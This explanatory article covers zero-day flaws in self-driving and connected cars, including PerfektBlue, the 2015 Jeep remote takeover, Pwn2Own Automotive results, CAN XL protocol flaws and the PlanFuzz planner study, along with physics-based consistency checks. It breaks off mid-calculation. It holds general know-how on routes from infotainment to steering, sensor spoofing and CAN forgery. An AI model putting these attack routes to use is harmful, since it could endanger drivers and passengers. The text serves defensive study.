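# Zero-day vulnerabilities in self-driving cars and detection by physical-consistency checks

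## What a zero-day is and where one can strike a self-driving car

A zero-day vulnerability is a flaw in software, firmware or hardware that the people who could fix it do not yet know about. They have therefore written no patch for it, and security tools that look for traces of known attacks have nothing to look for. The name refers to the zero days the maker has had to fix the flaw. Cars contain such flaws, as phones and office networks do, but the software of a self-driving car also steers and brakes. One defence, called a physical-consistency check, tests whether the car's measurements and commands fit together as the laws of motion require, without using any knowledge of the flaw or the attacker's method.

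### Vulnerability, exploit, patch

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary defines a *vulnerability* as a weakness in a system, its procedures or its implementation that "could be exploited or triggered by a threat source". An exploit is the input or program that uses the weakness, and a patch is the change to the software that removes it.

In practice, people use "zero-day" more loosely. NIST defines a *zero day attack* as one that exploits a "previously unknown" vulnerability, without specifying who was unaware of it. Google's threat analysts count a flaw only if someone maliciously exploited it before a public patch existed, and they found 90 of these in 2025 (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026, *Look What You Made Us Patch*). Their definition excludes flaws that nobody has exploited but can include one that the maker has known about for months. The CERT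 Coordination Center, which helps researchers and vendors handle flaws, avoids the term altogether and refers in its disclosure guide to newly discovered vulnerabilities for which no patch exists.

The strict definition of a zero-day, a flaw unknown to anyone who could fix it, is the useful one for studying detection. Once the maker knows about the flaw, it can write a patch and tell defenders what to look for.

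### The life of one flaw

Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, adopt nine dates in the life of a vulnerability from an older framework. A programmer or designer introduces the flaw, and someone discovers it. The vendor hears of it, acknowledges the report and produces a solution. The flaw becomes public, a third party may offer its own solution, and someone may publish an exploit. Finally, the owner of the affected system installs the fix. The order varies, and some of these events never happen.

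PerfektBlue, a set of four flaws in car Bluetooth software, went through most of them. The software, BlueSDK, comes from the supplier OpenSynergy and runs in infotainment systems, the dashboard units that handle the screen, the radio and the driver's phone. Public records rarely show when such flaws enter the code, because they list affected versions and not dates. OpenSynergy did not know of the PerfektBlue flaws until May 2024, so until then they were zero-days in the strict sense.

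The security-testing firm PCA Cyber Security found the flaws by analysing the compiled program, without access to the source code, CyberInsider reported. An attacker with the same equipment could in principle have done the same. According to SecurityWeek's *Millions of Cars Exposed to Remote Hacking via PerfektBlue Attack*, the firm's researchers chained some of the flaws into an exploit and ran it against recent infotainment models from Mercedes-Benz, Skoda and Volkswagen. The attacker has to be within Bluetooth range and pair a laptop with the unit, which takes at most one click from the user. The attacker can then track the car, record sound in the cabin and copy the phone book.

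PCA informed OpenSynergy in May 2024, and the supplier sent patches to its customers that September, according to its statement *PerfektBlue* (2025). A finder commonly gives the vendor a fixed period before publishing, often 90 days, as *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) explains. PCA waited more than a year so that the fix could spread, but some carmakers had still not received or installed the patch by June 2025, Information Security Buzz reported. PCA went public on 7 July 2025. In the strict sense, the zero-day had ended fourteen months earlier, when OpenSynergy read the report, but a car without the update was still as open to attack as before.

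Vendors sometimes choose not to patch a reported flaw. In June 2024 the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes researchers' findings to vendors, reported a Bluetooth flaw in a Harman Becker head unit that let a nearby attacker disable the device without authentication. The vendor replied in October that it would not fix the flaw, and the programme published it in April 2025 as *(0Day) Harman Becker MGU21 Bluetooth Improper Input Validation Denial-of-Service Vulnerability* (2025). According to VicOne's *From Pwn2Own Automotive*, Alpine, another maker of head units, assessed a reported Bluetooth flaw in its Halo9 system, accepted the remaining risk and left the software unchanged. Although the Harman Becker flaw is labelled "0Day", it was public and unpatched rather than unknown to its maker, which had been aware of it for ten months.

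It is hard to measure how long attackers can typically use a flaw before it becomes known. The most quoted figure, an average of 312 days, comes from an older study by Bilge and Dumitraş of 18 vulnerabilities in data from 11 million computers. Attacks on those flaws lasted from 19 days to 30 months before disclosure. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy tried to compute a related interval, from exploitation to patch, for 3,758 exploited vulnerabilities. They found dated evidence of a patch for only 15.7% of them, and no record of when the vendor first learned of any of them. In 59 cases they could establish that the patch evidence came later than the exploitation evidence, by a median of 7.6 days. That short median is probably not a reason for reassurance, because the exploitation date is mostly the date a catalogue listed the flaw, and the attacks may have begun long before. Neither figure is about cars,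 where a patch also has to pass through a chain of suppliers.

### From sensors to actuators

Most research on attacks treats a self-driving car as a pipeline in which each stage works on the output of the one before. *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 121 papers, uses this model to trace how a false reading leads to a wrong movement.

When a self-driving car catches up with a slower van, its cameras record images, its LiDAR measures distances by timing the return of laser pulses, and its radar does something similar with radio waves. A satellite receiver supplies the car's position, an inertial measurement unit supplies acceleration and rate of turn, and wheel sensors supply speed. Perception software turns the images and distance points into a list of objects, including a van 40 metres ahead, and tracks each object from one frame to the next. Localisation calculates the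 car's position. It must be accurate to within a lane, so it combines data from several sensors (sensor fusion) and compares them with a detailed map. Prediction estimates where the van will be in the next few seconds. Planning then chooses a path and a speed, such as for a lane change, and control converts the plan into steering angle and throttle or brake. The actuators, which are the motors and valves that move the steering and press the brakes, carry out the plan. This cycle runs many times a second.

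Some newer systems replace most of these stages with a single neural network that turns camera images into a driving path. Zhang and colleagues don't cover these systems, and their account of how errors travel may not apply to them.

In a modular car, an error can shrink or grow as it passes from one stage to the next. Sensor fusion may reject a false reading that other sensors contradict, leaving the car's driving unaffected. But Zhang and colleagues describe how later stages can amplify a weak attack. An attacker with a laser can make a LiDAR report a vehicle that is not there. Placing this ghost within five metres of a modern sensor, close enough to trigger hard braking at once, remains difficult, but creating a moving ghost at medium range is easier. If the attacker can sustain it over several frames, the prediction stage extends its course into the car's path and the planner brakes hard,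 even though every stage is working as intended.

The software behind such a pipeline is large. Haque, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026) examined Autoware, an open-source driving system, in *LLM-Assisted Dynamic Threat Analysis for Attacker-Reachable Software Weaknesses in Autonomous Vehicles*. They counted 1,857 relevant source files in 185 packages and traced 482 paths from an outside input to an output that matters for safety. Their tracing method is rough, and the paths it finds are places to inspect rather than proven attack routes. Waymo, Tesla and the other commercial developers keep their source code private, so outsiders cannot make the same count for the cars that carry most passengers.

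### The car's internal network

The driving computer steers the car through one of its electronic control units (ECUs). These are smaller embedded computers, and a car contains dozens of them, with separate units for jobs such as braking, power steering and locking the doors. Many ECUs exchange messages over shared wiring called the Controller Area Network, or CAN bus. Every unit on a stretch of the bus receives every message sent there. Each message carries a number that identifies its content, such as wheel speed, and sets its priority. The message does not identify its sender, and the original CAN design has no way to prove who sent it. A brake controller therefore cannot distinguish a genuine command from a well-made forgery from the message alone.

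In a self-driving car, this wiring may carry wheel speeds and steering angles to the driving computer and commands back from it. Its exposure depends largely on which other systems can reach it. Bastille (2025), a wireless-security company, notes that some manufacturers place a protective gateway between the infotainment unit and the rest of the car, while others let the two share a stretch of CAN. A single zero-day in the radio is seldom enough to complete an attack. Volkswagen maintains that PerfektBlue affects only infotainment functions, and nobody has demonstrated a way from those four flaws to the steering. PCA, in The Hacker News' *PerfektBlue Bluetooth Vulnerabilities* (2025), calls them an entry point and says that going further "might involve additional vulnerabilities". PCA did go further in a Nissan Leaf, where it started from Bluetooth, took over a communications processor and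 reached the CAN bus, and through it the mirrors, wipers, door locks and steering.

### Four places of attack

An attacker who wants the car to move wrongly can intervene at four places.

One place to attack is outside the car, where spoofing feeds a false signal to a working sensor. The attacker transmits forged satellite signals, fires timed laser pulses at the LiDAR or sticks a printed pattern on a road sign. The sensor accurately measures what reaches it, and no code in the car changes. Zhang and colleagues group the published spoofing attacks into 34 types, which cover cameras, LiDAR, radar, satellite receivers and inertial sensors.

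An attacker with malicious code inside the car, or a connection to its internal network, can also change readings between the sensor and the software that uses them. Autoware passes data as messages between separate programs, and unless the operator enforces a security policy, a new program can join the exchange and publish its own messages. Haque and colleagues point out that a forged message may be well formed but still stale, out of range or inconsistent with the rest of the data.

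Computers store fractions in a format that includes a special value, "not a number" (NaN), and any test of whether NaN is larger or smaller than another value returns false. *LLMSec-AV* (Haque, Dasgupta and Rahman, 2026) gives a short illustrative program that caps a steering command by testing whether it is above the maximum or below the minimum. Both tests return false for NaN, so it reaches the actuator uncapped. In Autoware, the larger team counted 2,274 validation checks, of which 1,789 compare a value with a range or threshold. Only 22 test whether data are out of date, and 6 test whether a number is valid.

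An attacker can also target the car's decisions and commands. In this case the sensor readings are correct, but malicious code or a flaw in the program's logic produces a wrong result from them. An intruder may send a forged steering command over the CAN bus. A planner may stop for a harmless object beside the road, and someone who knows this can put the object there without running any code on the car. *LLMSec-AV* describes a subtler case, in which one part of the program overwrites the car's stored position while another part is still reading it. The controller then computes a command for a position that the car never occupied, and the command looks normal.

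The last place an attacker can strike is the monitor, the software that checks all the other components. An attacker who can alter it can switch off the alarm or raise the threshold at which it sounds. Research on detection often assumes a trusted monitor, one that the attacker cannot change. Attacks on other systems give some reason for caution about that assumption. Of the 90 zero-days that Charrier and colleagues counted for 2025, 21 were in security and networking products. *Zero Day Attacks* (Jibunoh, Khanchi and Makanju, 2026), a review of twenty years of documented incidents, also found that attacks on defensive mechanisms have become more common. These cases come mainly from business software, so they do not establish how exposed a monitor in a car would be.

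### Which of these are zero-days

Malicious code that alters readings, commands or the monitor must first get into the car. If it enters through a flaw that the maker doesn't know about, that flaw is a zero-day in the strict sense. Code that enters through PerfektBlue in a car that missed the update may have the same effect on the road, but it uses an old flaw. A mistake in driving logic is also a zero-day until someone responsible for the code notices it. Such mistakes can stay hidden for a long time. Charrier and colleagues note that design flaws in general are harder for the vendor to detect because the software is behaving as designed.

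False signals from outside the car exploit a vulnerability, but they fit the definition of a zero-day less well because the weakness is already public. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability* page includes design decisions and unexpected interactions between systems among the causes of vulnerabilities. The vehicle-security standard ISO/SAE 21434, quoted in NIST's *weakness* entry, refers to any "defect or characteristic that may lead to undesirable behavior", which includes a receiver's acceptance of forged satellite signals. Researchers have published on sensor spoofing since at least 2017, and every manufacturer can read their papers. The weakness may still have no patch, because removing it can require a different sensor or a different signal, which a software update can't provide.

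A new attack on a particular LiDAR or recognition network, by contrast, can take the manufacturer by surprise. Researchers who attack machine-learning systems tend to publish without first warning the developers, according to *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (2021), so a carmaker may learn of the weakness on the same day as everyone else. Until then, it is fair to call the weakness a zero-day.

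### Checking a reading against physics

However an attacker gets in, the car must obey the laws of motion, but a false reading may not. At 72 kilometres per hour, or 20 metres per second, a car covers 2 metres in a tenth of a second. If the speedometer shows 72 but two position fixes taken a tenth of a second apart differ by 10 metres, the position and speed readings cannot both be right, because the car would have had to travel at 360 kilometres per hour to cover that distance.

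This comparison is the simplest form of physical-consistency check. It gives the same result whether a forged satellite signal changed the reported position or malicious code altered it on the way to the driving computer, and it needs no earlier example of either attack. However, it does not distinguish an attack from a broken aerial or show which of the two instruments is wrong.

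## Unknown flaws in ordinary vehicle code, from the 2015 Jeep to Pwn2Own Automotive 2026

The best-documented takeover of a car through an unknown flaw involved an ordinary, human-driven 2014 Jeep Cherokee. In *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle*, Valasek and Miller (2015) describe how they reached the Jeep's brakes and steering over the mobile phone network, without touching the car. The Jeep could not drive itself, but its computers could already brake and steer because it had adaptive cruise control, automatic braking before a collision and a parking assistant. A self-driving car depends on the same kind of electronic control for all its driving.

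### From the radio to the brakes

Valasek and Miller got in through the head unit, the dashboard computer that runs the radio and navigation. Programs inside it exchanged requests through a messaging service, which also accepted requests from outside without a password. They found a programming mistake in the service but did not need it, because the service also had a deliberately built function that would run any command a caller supplied.

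At first they could reach the service only over the car's Wi-Fi, from about 32 metres away. Then they noticed that it was also open on the mobile connection. They expected the network operator, Sprint, to block traffic between customers' devices, but it did not. Valasek, in Pittsburgh, contacted a Jeep in St. Louis.

Control of the head unit let the researchers control the radio, fan and display and read the car's location. They could not yet control the brakes, because the unit's main chip could not send messages on the CAN bus. A second chip could, and the main chip was able to install new software on it, as it would during an update. The researchers used this to install a modified version of the second chip's software. The head unit was connected to both of the Jeep's CAN buses, including the one for braking, power steering and the engine, and nothing in the network's layout blocked its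 messages to those systems.

The car's speed limited what the researchers could do next. They used ordinary messages, which circulate whenever the car is on, to work the indicators and door locks and falsify the rev counter. To interfere with the engine or disable the brakes, they needed the diagnostic messages that mechanics use, which most control units ignore above about 5 to 10 miles per hour. Steering had the same limit because they had to silence the parking assistant with a diagnostic message before sending steering commands in its place. Scientific American's *Recall Shows That a Hack Attack on Car Controls Is a Credible Threat* reports that, in a test drive for the magazine Wired, the researchers cut the transmission and later the brakes, and the Jeep ended up in a ditch beside the highway.

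Valasek and Miller told Fiat Chrysler about the exposed service in October 2014, about the second chip in March 2015 and about the mobile route in May. The company released a patch on 16 July. A week later, after Wired had published its article, the company began recalling vehicles with two models of head unit from the supplier Harman, according to *Jeep Defect Investigation RQ15004*. TruckCodex's *Recall 15V461000* lists 1,416,903 vehicles. Sprint also blocked the traffic. Strictly speaking, the zero-day had ended in October 2014, when the company learned of the exposed service, but for another seven months it had no report that an attacker could use the flaw from the other side of the country.

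### What a physical check would have caught in the Jeep

When the researchers' commands turned the steering, the front wheels moved and the car turned, and its sensors measured both correctly. A monitor comparing the steering angle with the rate of turn would have found that they agreed. To detect the attack, a monitor would have had to compare the driver's inputs with the commands going to the control units, because no driver had given the steering command.

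Brakes are a simpler example. Suppose the car is rolling at 8 miles per hour (3.6 metres per second) and the driver presses the pedal hard enough to slow it by 5 metres per second every second. After 0.3 seconds, its speed should be about 2.1 metres per second. If an attacker has disabled the brakes, it will still be close to 3.6. The pedal sensor and the wheel-speed sensors are both accurate, but together their readings are inconsistent with working brakes.

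A basic motion check would have helped detect some of the other forgeries. In a given gear, engine speed and road speed keep a roughly fixed ratio, so a false rev-counter reading would soon have failed to match the road speed. Valasek and Miller also point out that an attacker who forged the speed reading might get control units to accept diagnostic messages in a fast-moving car. Comparing the reading with successive satellite positions would expose that forgery.

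The Jeep did have a consistency check, but it compared messages with each other rather than with physics. When the researchers sent a command to brake while the real collision-prevention system was sending the opposite, the brake controller detected the conflict and switched collision prevention off. In a Toyota Prius they had studied earlier, the controller followed whichever message arrived more often, so they could override the real messages by flooding the network with their own. The Jeep's rule was safer, but it let an intruder disable a safety feature by creating a conflict. It also stopped working once the researchers had silenced the real sender, because there were no longer any conflicting messages to detect. A monitor that compares two sources therefore has to treat sudden silence from either one as a warning.

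A self-driving car has no driver's pedal or steering input to compare commands with. The nearest substitute is the driving computer's plan. If the computer has planned a gentle left bend and the power steering receives a command for a hard right, something between the two has gone wrong. This check would expose an intruder who came in through the radio, as Valasek and Miller did, but not one inside the driving computer, who could change the plan to match the command.

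### Three years of Pwn2Own Automotive

The Jeep was one model, and its makers fixed the flaw more than a decade ago. Pwn2Own Automotive, an annual contest that the Zero Day Initiative and the car-security company VicOne began in 2024, provides more recent examples. Contestants break into car equipment within a time limit and win prizes for previously unreported flaws. Vendors then have 90 days to release fixes before the organisers publish the details, according to Vumetric's *Hackers earn $1,132,500 for 29 zero-days at Pwn2Own Vancouver* (2024).

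VicOne's *Pwn2Own Automotive Day 3* confirms that the first contest produced 49 different zero-days. *Pwn2Own Automotive 2025* (Childs, 2025) reports the same number for the second, and *Pwn2Own Automotive 2026* (Childs, 2026) reports 76 for the third.

| Contest | Different zero-days | Prize money | Prize money per zero-day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 49 | $1,323,750 | about $27,000 |
| 2025 | 49 | $886,250 | about $18,100 |
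| 2026 | 76 | $1,047,000 | about $13,800 |

The contest now pays half as much per zero-day as it did two years ago. Prizes depend partly on the target, and hacking a radio earns far less than hacking a car, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that flaws have become easier to find.

Most targets have been infotainment units and chargers for electric cars. In 2025 no vehicle was a target, according to *Pwn2Own Automotive 2025 Ends with 49 New Zero-Days*. Contestants that year attacked head units from Alpine, Kenwood and Sony, chargers from six makers, and Automotive Grade Linux, an open-source operating system for cars. On the last day in 2026, a team from Juurin Oy broke into a fast charger by exploiting a gap between when it checks something and when it acts on it, and installed a playable version of the game Doom. Briefly's *Automotive systems get pwned at Pwn2Own Automotive 2026* adds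 that the French team Synacktiv took full control of a Tesla infotainment system.

None of the final-day results for 2025 or 2026 describes an entry that reached steering or braking. The closest result came from a different Pwn2Own contest, in Vancouver in March 2024, where Synacktiv won a Tesla Model 3 and $200,000. Vumetric reported that the team took over one of the car's control units, and with it the CAN bus, in under 30 seconds. That time covers running the finished exploit, not finding the flaw. Valasek and Miller had roughly the same control of the bus before they started on the brakes, but Vumetric's account mentions no attempt to steer or stop the Tesla.

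Many of the flaws belong to types programmers have known about for decades. In 2024 the most common was the stack-based buffer overflow, with 17 cases, according to VicOne's *From Bug Bounty to Battlefield*. This happens when a program sets aside a fixed amount of memory for incoming data and fails to check that the data will fit. The excess overwrites adjacent memory, which may include the address of the next instruction. In 2025 contestants also used downgrade flaws for the first time. Such a flaw, which may itself be a zero-day, lets an attacker install an older version of a device's software and exploit flaws that the maker has since patched.

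### Why carmakers do not see these flaws coming

Carmakers miss even these familiar types of mistake partly because much of the code comes from other companies. Harman supplied head units for Ram trucks, Dodges and Chryslers as well as Jeeps, so a weakness in its product affected several brands. Suppliers in turn use libraries, which are ready-made pieces of code written by other people, and a carmaker that does not know its head unit contains a particular library has no reason to examine it. On 30 April 2026, Ning (2026), in *Automotive CAN Protocol Libraries*, reported buffer overflows in small open-source libraries that handle CAN messages, some with a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. Black & White Path, in *16 CVEs Reveal Hidden Risks in Automotive Open‑Source Components*, counts sixteen flaws disclosed at about that time and attributes them to code that did not adequately check values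 in incoming messages.

Öz (2026) reports in *Your Car's Biggest Security Weakness Could Be Somewhere Unexpected* that researchers at the University of Gothenburg and Chalmers University of Technology ran five scanning tools over 20 open-source projects used in automotive software or its development and found 827 vulnerable libraries. Srijita Basu, one of the researchers, advises manufacturers to keep a list of the components in their software and scan them regularly. *Security Vulnerabilities in Software Supply Chain for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) applies similar tools to open-source self-driving software. Scanning is sensible, but a scanner that looks up libraries in a list of known flaws can only find flaws that somebody has already reported.

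A supplier might even plant the weakness on purpose. NISCG (2026), the group in which EU member states coordinate their network security, names this among the top risks for connected and automated vehicles. It is concerned that a government or military could press a supplier to hide malicious code in a product or deliver it in a routine update. The supplier already has legitimate access, so it could bypass many of the controls that type-approval rules, such as UN Regulation 155, require. As with any zero-day, the carmaker would not know about the flaw, but the supplier, which is best placed to fix it, would.

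Other flaws exist only in combination. Each link in the Jeep chain had a legitimate purpose. Programs in a head unit need to exchange requests, phones on one network may have reasons to contact each other, a chip needs some way to receive updates, and a dashboard screen is more useful if it can communicate with the rest of the car. A reviewer could reasonably have approved any one of these alone. Reviewing all the combinations is much harder, because there are so many. Autoware's 185 packages, for example, make 17,020 possible pairs and more than a million groups of three. Most of these packages never interact, but a reviewer first has to find out which ones do. Contestants at Pwn2Own routinely look for combinations. Synacktiv's takeover of the Tesla infotainment system combined an information leak with a flaw that let the team write outside the proper area of memory.

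New connections can also make old code dangerous. In 2010 academic researchers showed that they could affect a car's engine and brakes by sending messages over its CAN bus, and critics replied that anyone with that much access could simply cut a cable. A year later the same groups gained access to the bus remotely. Parking assistants and lane-keeping systems first made steering a target, without any new mistake in the steering software, because they required the power steering to accept commands over the bus.

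More recently, the connections have been to phones and remote servers. The Gothenburg and Chalmers researchers also analysed 413 automotive vulnerabilities that entered public records between January 2022 and September 2024. External applications, such as phone apps and web services, accounted for 36.2% of them. Chips and embedded software accounted for 23.5%, and telematics, the systems that send vehicle data to the maker, for 14.8%. Öz reports that the share of external software was higher than in 2010–2019 even when the team applied an earlier study's method to the new records. A flaw in a phone app may expose only the owner's travel history. Basu worries that an intruder could go further if the boundaries inside the car are weak, but she stresses that the findings do not mean every flaw gives access to driving controls.

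### Seven flaws in a new network standard

CAN XL, the newest version of the Controller Area Network, carries more data than older versions and has new security features. Saman Zonouz of Georgia Tech expects it to become the main network for driver-assistance systems. He and colleagues at Georgia Tech and two other institutions found seven previously unknown flaws in its rules and confirmed them in commercial hardware on a test bench. Georgia Tech's *Study Uncovers Security Weaknesses in Next-Generation Vehicle Technology* (2026) reports that CAN XL's core rules for sending messages and handling errors also keep every known weakness of the older versions.

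The attacker must already control one computer on the network, so the CAN XL flaws do not provide a way into the car. The attacker can then intercept and replace messages or force another computer off the network. Several of the attacks were faster and harder to detect than similar ones on the original CAN. Because the flaws are in the standard, a supplier that follows it will build them in, and testing the product against the standard will not reveal them. Few production vehicles use CAN XL, so there is still time to change the standard. One company has already released a fix for its device.

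One attack that matters particularly for physical-consistency checks lets the attacker send different information to different computers on the same network. A monitor on the bus might receive a normal steering command while the power steering receives a dangerous one, and the monitor could not detect the difference by comparing the messages it had received. The car's actual movement would still reveal the false command, so the monitor would work better with its own sensors or a direct connection to the ones it relies on.

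### What the counts measure

Counts of reported flaws depend heavily on where people have looked. In *Understanding the Changing Landscape of Automotive Software Vulnerabilities*, Basu and Staron (2025) collected 1,663 automotive flaws from 2018 to September 2024 and sorted them by component. Chips and embedded software accounted for 334 in 2019, 22 in 2023 and only one in the first nine months of 2024. Car chips are unlikely to have become almost flawless in five years. Basu and Staron attribute the 2019 peak to many reports about chips from one maker, Qualcomm.

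The totals also depend on how flaws are counted. Basu and Staron searched the US vulnerability database for terms such as carmakers' names, then removed false matches by hand. This search could miss a flaw in a general-purpose chip if the description never mentioned a car. Their yearly figures for 2022 to September 2024 add up to 530 flaws, while the later study by the same research group reports 413 for the same period. External applications account for a similar share in both, about 32% and 36%, so the shift towards apps and web services seems better supported than any of the totals. VicOne estimates that about 11% of automotive flaws never reach the main public catalogue.

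*Automotive cyber vulnerabilities more than double in Q2* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that PCA Cyber Security, the firm that discovered PerfektBlue, counted 161 high-severity automotive flaws in the second quarter of 2026, up from 75 in the first. The software in the world's cars cannot have become twice as bad in three months, so most of those flaws were probably there in the first quarter, but nobody had reported them.

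### Estimating the flaws nobody has found

There is a way to estimate what a search has missed, which ecologists use to count fish in a lake. They mark the fish in one catch, release them and see how many marked fish turn up in the next. The same calculation works for flaws. Suppose that one team finds 20 flaws in a head unit and another, working separately, finds 30. Six flaws appear on both lists. The second team has therefore found 6 of the first team's 20, or 30%. If it found 30% of all the other flaws too, then its 30 finds are 30% of the total, and the total is:

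20 × 30 ÷ 6 = 100

Together the teams have found 44 different flaws, which leaves about 56 still unknown.

With such a small overlap, chance can change the estimate substantially. Four shared flaws would have given 150, and nine would have given 67. A more serious problem is the assumption that every flaw is equally easy to find. Suppose the head unit has 500 flaws, of which 10 are easy to find and 490 are hard. The first team finds 6 easy flaws and 14 hard ones, and the second finds 9 easy and 21 hard. On average, they will share 5.4 of the easy flaws (6 × 9 ÷ 10) and 0.6 of the hard ones (14 × 21 ÷ 490), or 6 in all. The teams' totals and overlap are the same as before, so the formula still gives 100, although there are 500 flaws.

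The formula can also overestimate the number of flaws. If one team tests Bluetooth and the other tests the USB port, they may find only one flaw in common, and the formula then gives 600. It also assumes that the software stays the same between the two searches and that the teams can tell when they have found the same flaw, which can be hard when one mistake causes several failures.

Pwn2Own's organisers record a "collision" when a contestant uses a flaw that someone else has already found. On the final day in 2026, 7 of the 13 entries that Childs lists involved a collision, compared with 3 of 10 on the final day in 2025. That suggests that several teams are finding the same easy flaws, but it would be a mistake to put these figures into the formula. The organisers also count a collision when a flaw was already known before the contest, as VicOne's *Pwn2Own Automotive 2026* explains. Contestants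 also don't try to find every flaw in a product, because they choose targets with the prizes in mind and can stop looking once they have a working exploit.

Valasek and Miller tried the method on cars instead of flaws. They scanned Sprint's network for vulnerable vehicles and found about 2,700, with 21 duplicates. From this they estimated that about 382,000 vehicles were vulnerable, give or take 89,000. The recall covered nearly four times as many, and they conceded that their estimate was "a bit low". Some of the recalled vehicles may never have been reachable. But scans were also likely to miss cars that were often switched off or out of coverage, just as both teams are likely to miss a hard-to-find flaw. When two teams search in the same places, the estimate is best treated as a rough minimum.

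### What AI has changed

The Jeep exploit followed three years of research by two specialists. In 2026 AI systems made this kind of work much faster. On 7 April the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that finds unknown flaws and turns them into working exploits without human help after the first instruction. According to SecureWorld's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Autonomously Discovers, Exploits Zero-Days* (2026), it has done so in every major operating system and web browser, whereas earlier models could find flaws but rarely exploit them. Anthropic limited access to a small group of organisations, for defensive work.

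Defenders have already gained from this. Version 150 of the Firefox browser fixed 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found, according to FoxxeLabs' *Claude Mythos Discovers Thousands of Zero-Days*. In January, another company's AI system found 12 flaws in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. Cars benefit from such work wherever they share software with other computers.

The evidence about AI and car software in particular is thinner. Black & White Path links the sixteen library flaws of spring 2026 to AI-assisted research, and PCA attributes part of the rise in its count to AI. However, PCA sells security services, and Mitchell's account of its report does not separate the flaws AI found from those people found. Commercial self-driving software is also harder to examine than a browser because its source code is private, though PCA found the PerfektBlue flaws without source code.

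Attackers can use the same methods. In Fortune's *A San Francisco tech prankster got 50 Waymos ordered* (2026), a security expert named Abdelkader warns that AI has greatly shortened the time needed to find and exploit a flaw in a robotaxi. Repairs to cars have not sped up to match. Upstream's *The Reality Check of AI-Turbocharged Vulnerabilities* points out that a fix may have to work across several generations of control unit, regional variants and suppliers' components, in systems that have been in production for 10 to 15 years. In *An AUTOSAR-Aligned Architectural Study of Vulnerabilities in Automotive SoC Software*, Basu, Haraldsson and colleagues found critical modules with long patch delays in software for automotive chips. A browser maker can put 271 fixes in its next release, but a carmaker would probably need years to get that many into its customers' cars.

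AI is therefore likely to shorten the time a flaw stays unknown and, at least for a while, to increase the number of flaws that are known but unpatched. It may also make it harder to estimate how many flaws remain, because two teams that use the same model will tend to find the same flaws, and this overlap will make the software look nearly free of undiscovered flaws when it is not.

### Attacks on self-driving cars in service

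No malicious exploit that took control of a self-driving car in passenger service appears to be publicly documented as of late 2026. NISCG writes that research and recorded incidents "clearly show" that connected and automated vehicles can be hacked, with consequences that include full remote takeover, but its statement does not separate laboratory demonstrations from crimes, or ordinary connected cars from automated ones. The Jeep hack, which was a demonstration, would fit its description. Fiat Chrysler maintained at the time that no unlawful remote hack of its vehicles had ever happened in the real world, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Fiat Chrysler recalls 1.4 million Dodge, Jeep, Ram vehicles over hacking concerns*.

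Criminals attack the car industry mostly for money and data. Upstream (2026) counted 494 publicly reported incidents in 2025 across cars and related transport services and attributed 71% of them to malicious actors. Ransom demands were made in 44%, and 68% led to a loss of data or privacy. Upstream sells protection against such attacks and decides what counts as an incident, so the total is less informative than the kinds of harm. The Gothenburg and Chalmers researchers, who had no product to sell, found only 17 flaws relevant to cars from their study period in the US government's catalogue of flaws known to have been exploited.

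The lack of a documented case is only moderately reassuring. Self-driving cars are still a small part of traffic, and a thief gains more from stealing a customer database than from making a taxi swerve. An attack might also go unrecognised, since unexplained braking looks much the same whether an intruder or a bug causes it. VicOne's *Beyond the Vehicle* places much of robotaxis' current exposure in the cloud services that coordinate a fleet, where one intrusion could disrupt many cars at once.

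In the closest real event, a prankster named Walz got 50 Waymo robotaxis ordered to the same San Francisco street. Fortune calls this a DDOS, or distributed denial of service, in which a large number of requests overwhelms a system. The prank involved no intrusion. Each order was an ordinary use of the service, and the only unusual thing was that all 50 were for the same street.

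## Unknown flaws in driving logic and the PlanFuzz study

An attacker can make some self-driving software stop the car without breaking into its computers. Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022) showed in *Too Afraid to Drive* that cardboard boxes or parked bicycles beside the road could be enough. They studied behavioural planning, the part of the software that decides whether to keep going, stop or change lanes. Their tool, PlanFuzz, searches for situations in which the software stops or gives up a manoeuvre unnecessarily. It found nine previously unknown flaws of this kind in two open-source driving systems, Baidu's Apollo and Autoware.

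The team calls these flaws semantic denial of service. The program keeps running normally, but the car stops doing its job. The attacker may only add ordinary objects that keep to the rules of the road. Putting a box in the middle of the lane doesn't count, because any car should stop for that. A later dissertation, *Automatic discovery and diagnosis of security and safety defects in autonomous driving* (Wan, 2025), describes the flaws as zero-days.

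### How PlanFuzz searches

Fuzzing means running a program on many automatically varied inputs and watching for failures. An ordinary fuzzer looks for program crashes, so it would miss a planner that decides to wait for a parked bicycle. Wan and colleagues therefore defined failure using rules they call planning invariants, which cover eight common driving situations. Each rule gives a situation, the objects that may be present and what the car should still do. The lane-following rule, for example, applies when static objects lie entirely outside the lanes the car plans to use, other vehicles stay behind the car or in their own lanes, and pedestrians are off the road and not heading towards it. If the planner still decides to stop under these conditions, PlanFuzz reports a violation.

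The same rules limit how the tool can change a scene. PlanFuzz starts from a snapshot of a normal simulated drive, adds objects within 80 metres of the car and varies their positions at random. If a change pushes a box into the lane, the tool moves it to a permitted spot, often on the far side of the road. The planner receives the true position and size of every object, so camera or LiDAR errors cannot cause a violation.

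Random changes alone would waste much of the search, so PlanFuzz also measures how close each scene comes to causing a stop. For example, to check whether a lane is blocked, Apollo 5.0 adds a 0.4-metre safety buffer to each static object beside the lane and compares the width that remains with the car's width, which it takes to be 2.11 metres. In a lane 2.7 metres wide, with one box just outside the left edge and another 1 metre outside the right edge, 2.3 metres remain, which is 0.19 more than the car needs. Moving the second box to 0.3 metres from the edge leaves 2.2 metres, which is 0.09 more than the car needs. The car drives past in both cases, so a search that recorded only whether it stopped would rank the two scenes equally. PlanFuzz reads the two widths that Apollo compares, keeps the scene with the smaller difference and varies it again. If a later change puts the box 0.1 metres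 from the edge, only 2.0 metres remain and the car stops.

PlanFuzz took 46 seconds on average to find a flaw, compared with 208 seconds without the guidance and 165 seconds without the step that moves objects to permitted places. A general-purpose fuzzer found none of the nine flaws in 24 hours. These times come from starting scenes that had already led PlanFuzz to the flaws, so searching an unfamiliar planner would probably take much longer.

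### Two boxes beside an empty lane

If both boxes stand right at the edges of the 2.7-metre lane, the calculation is:

2.7 − 2 × 0.4 = 1.9 metres

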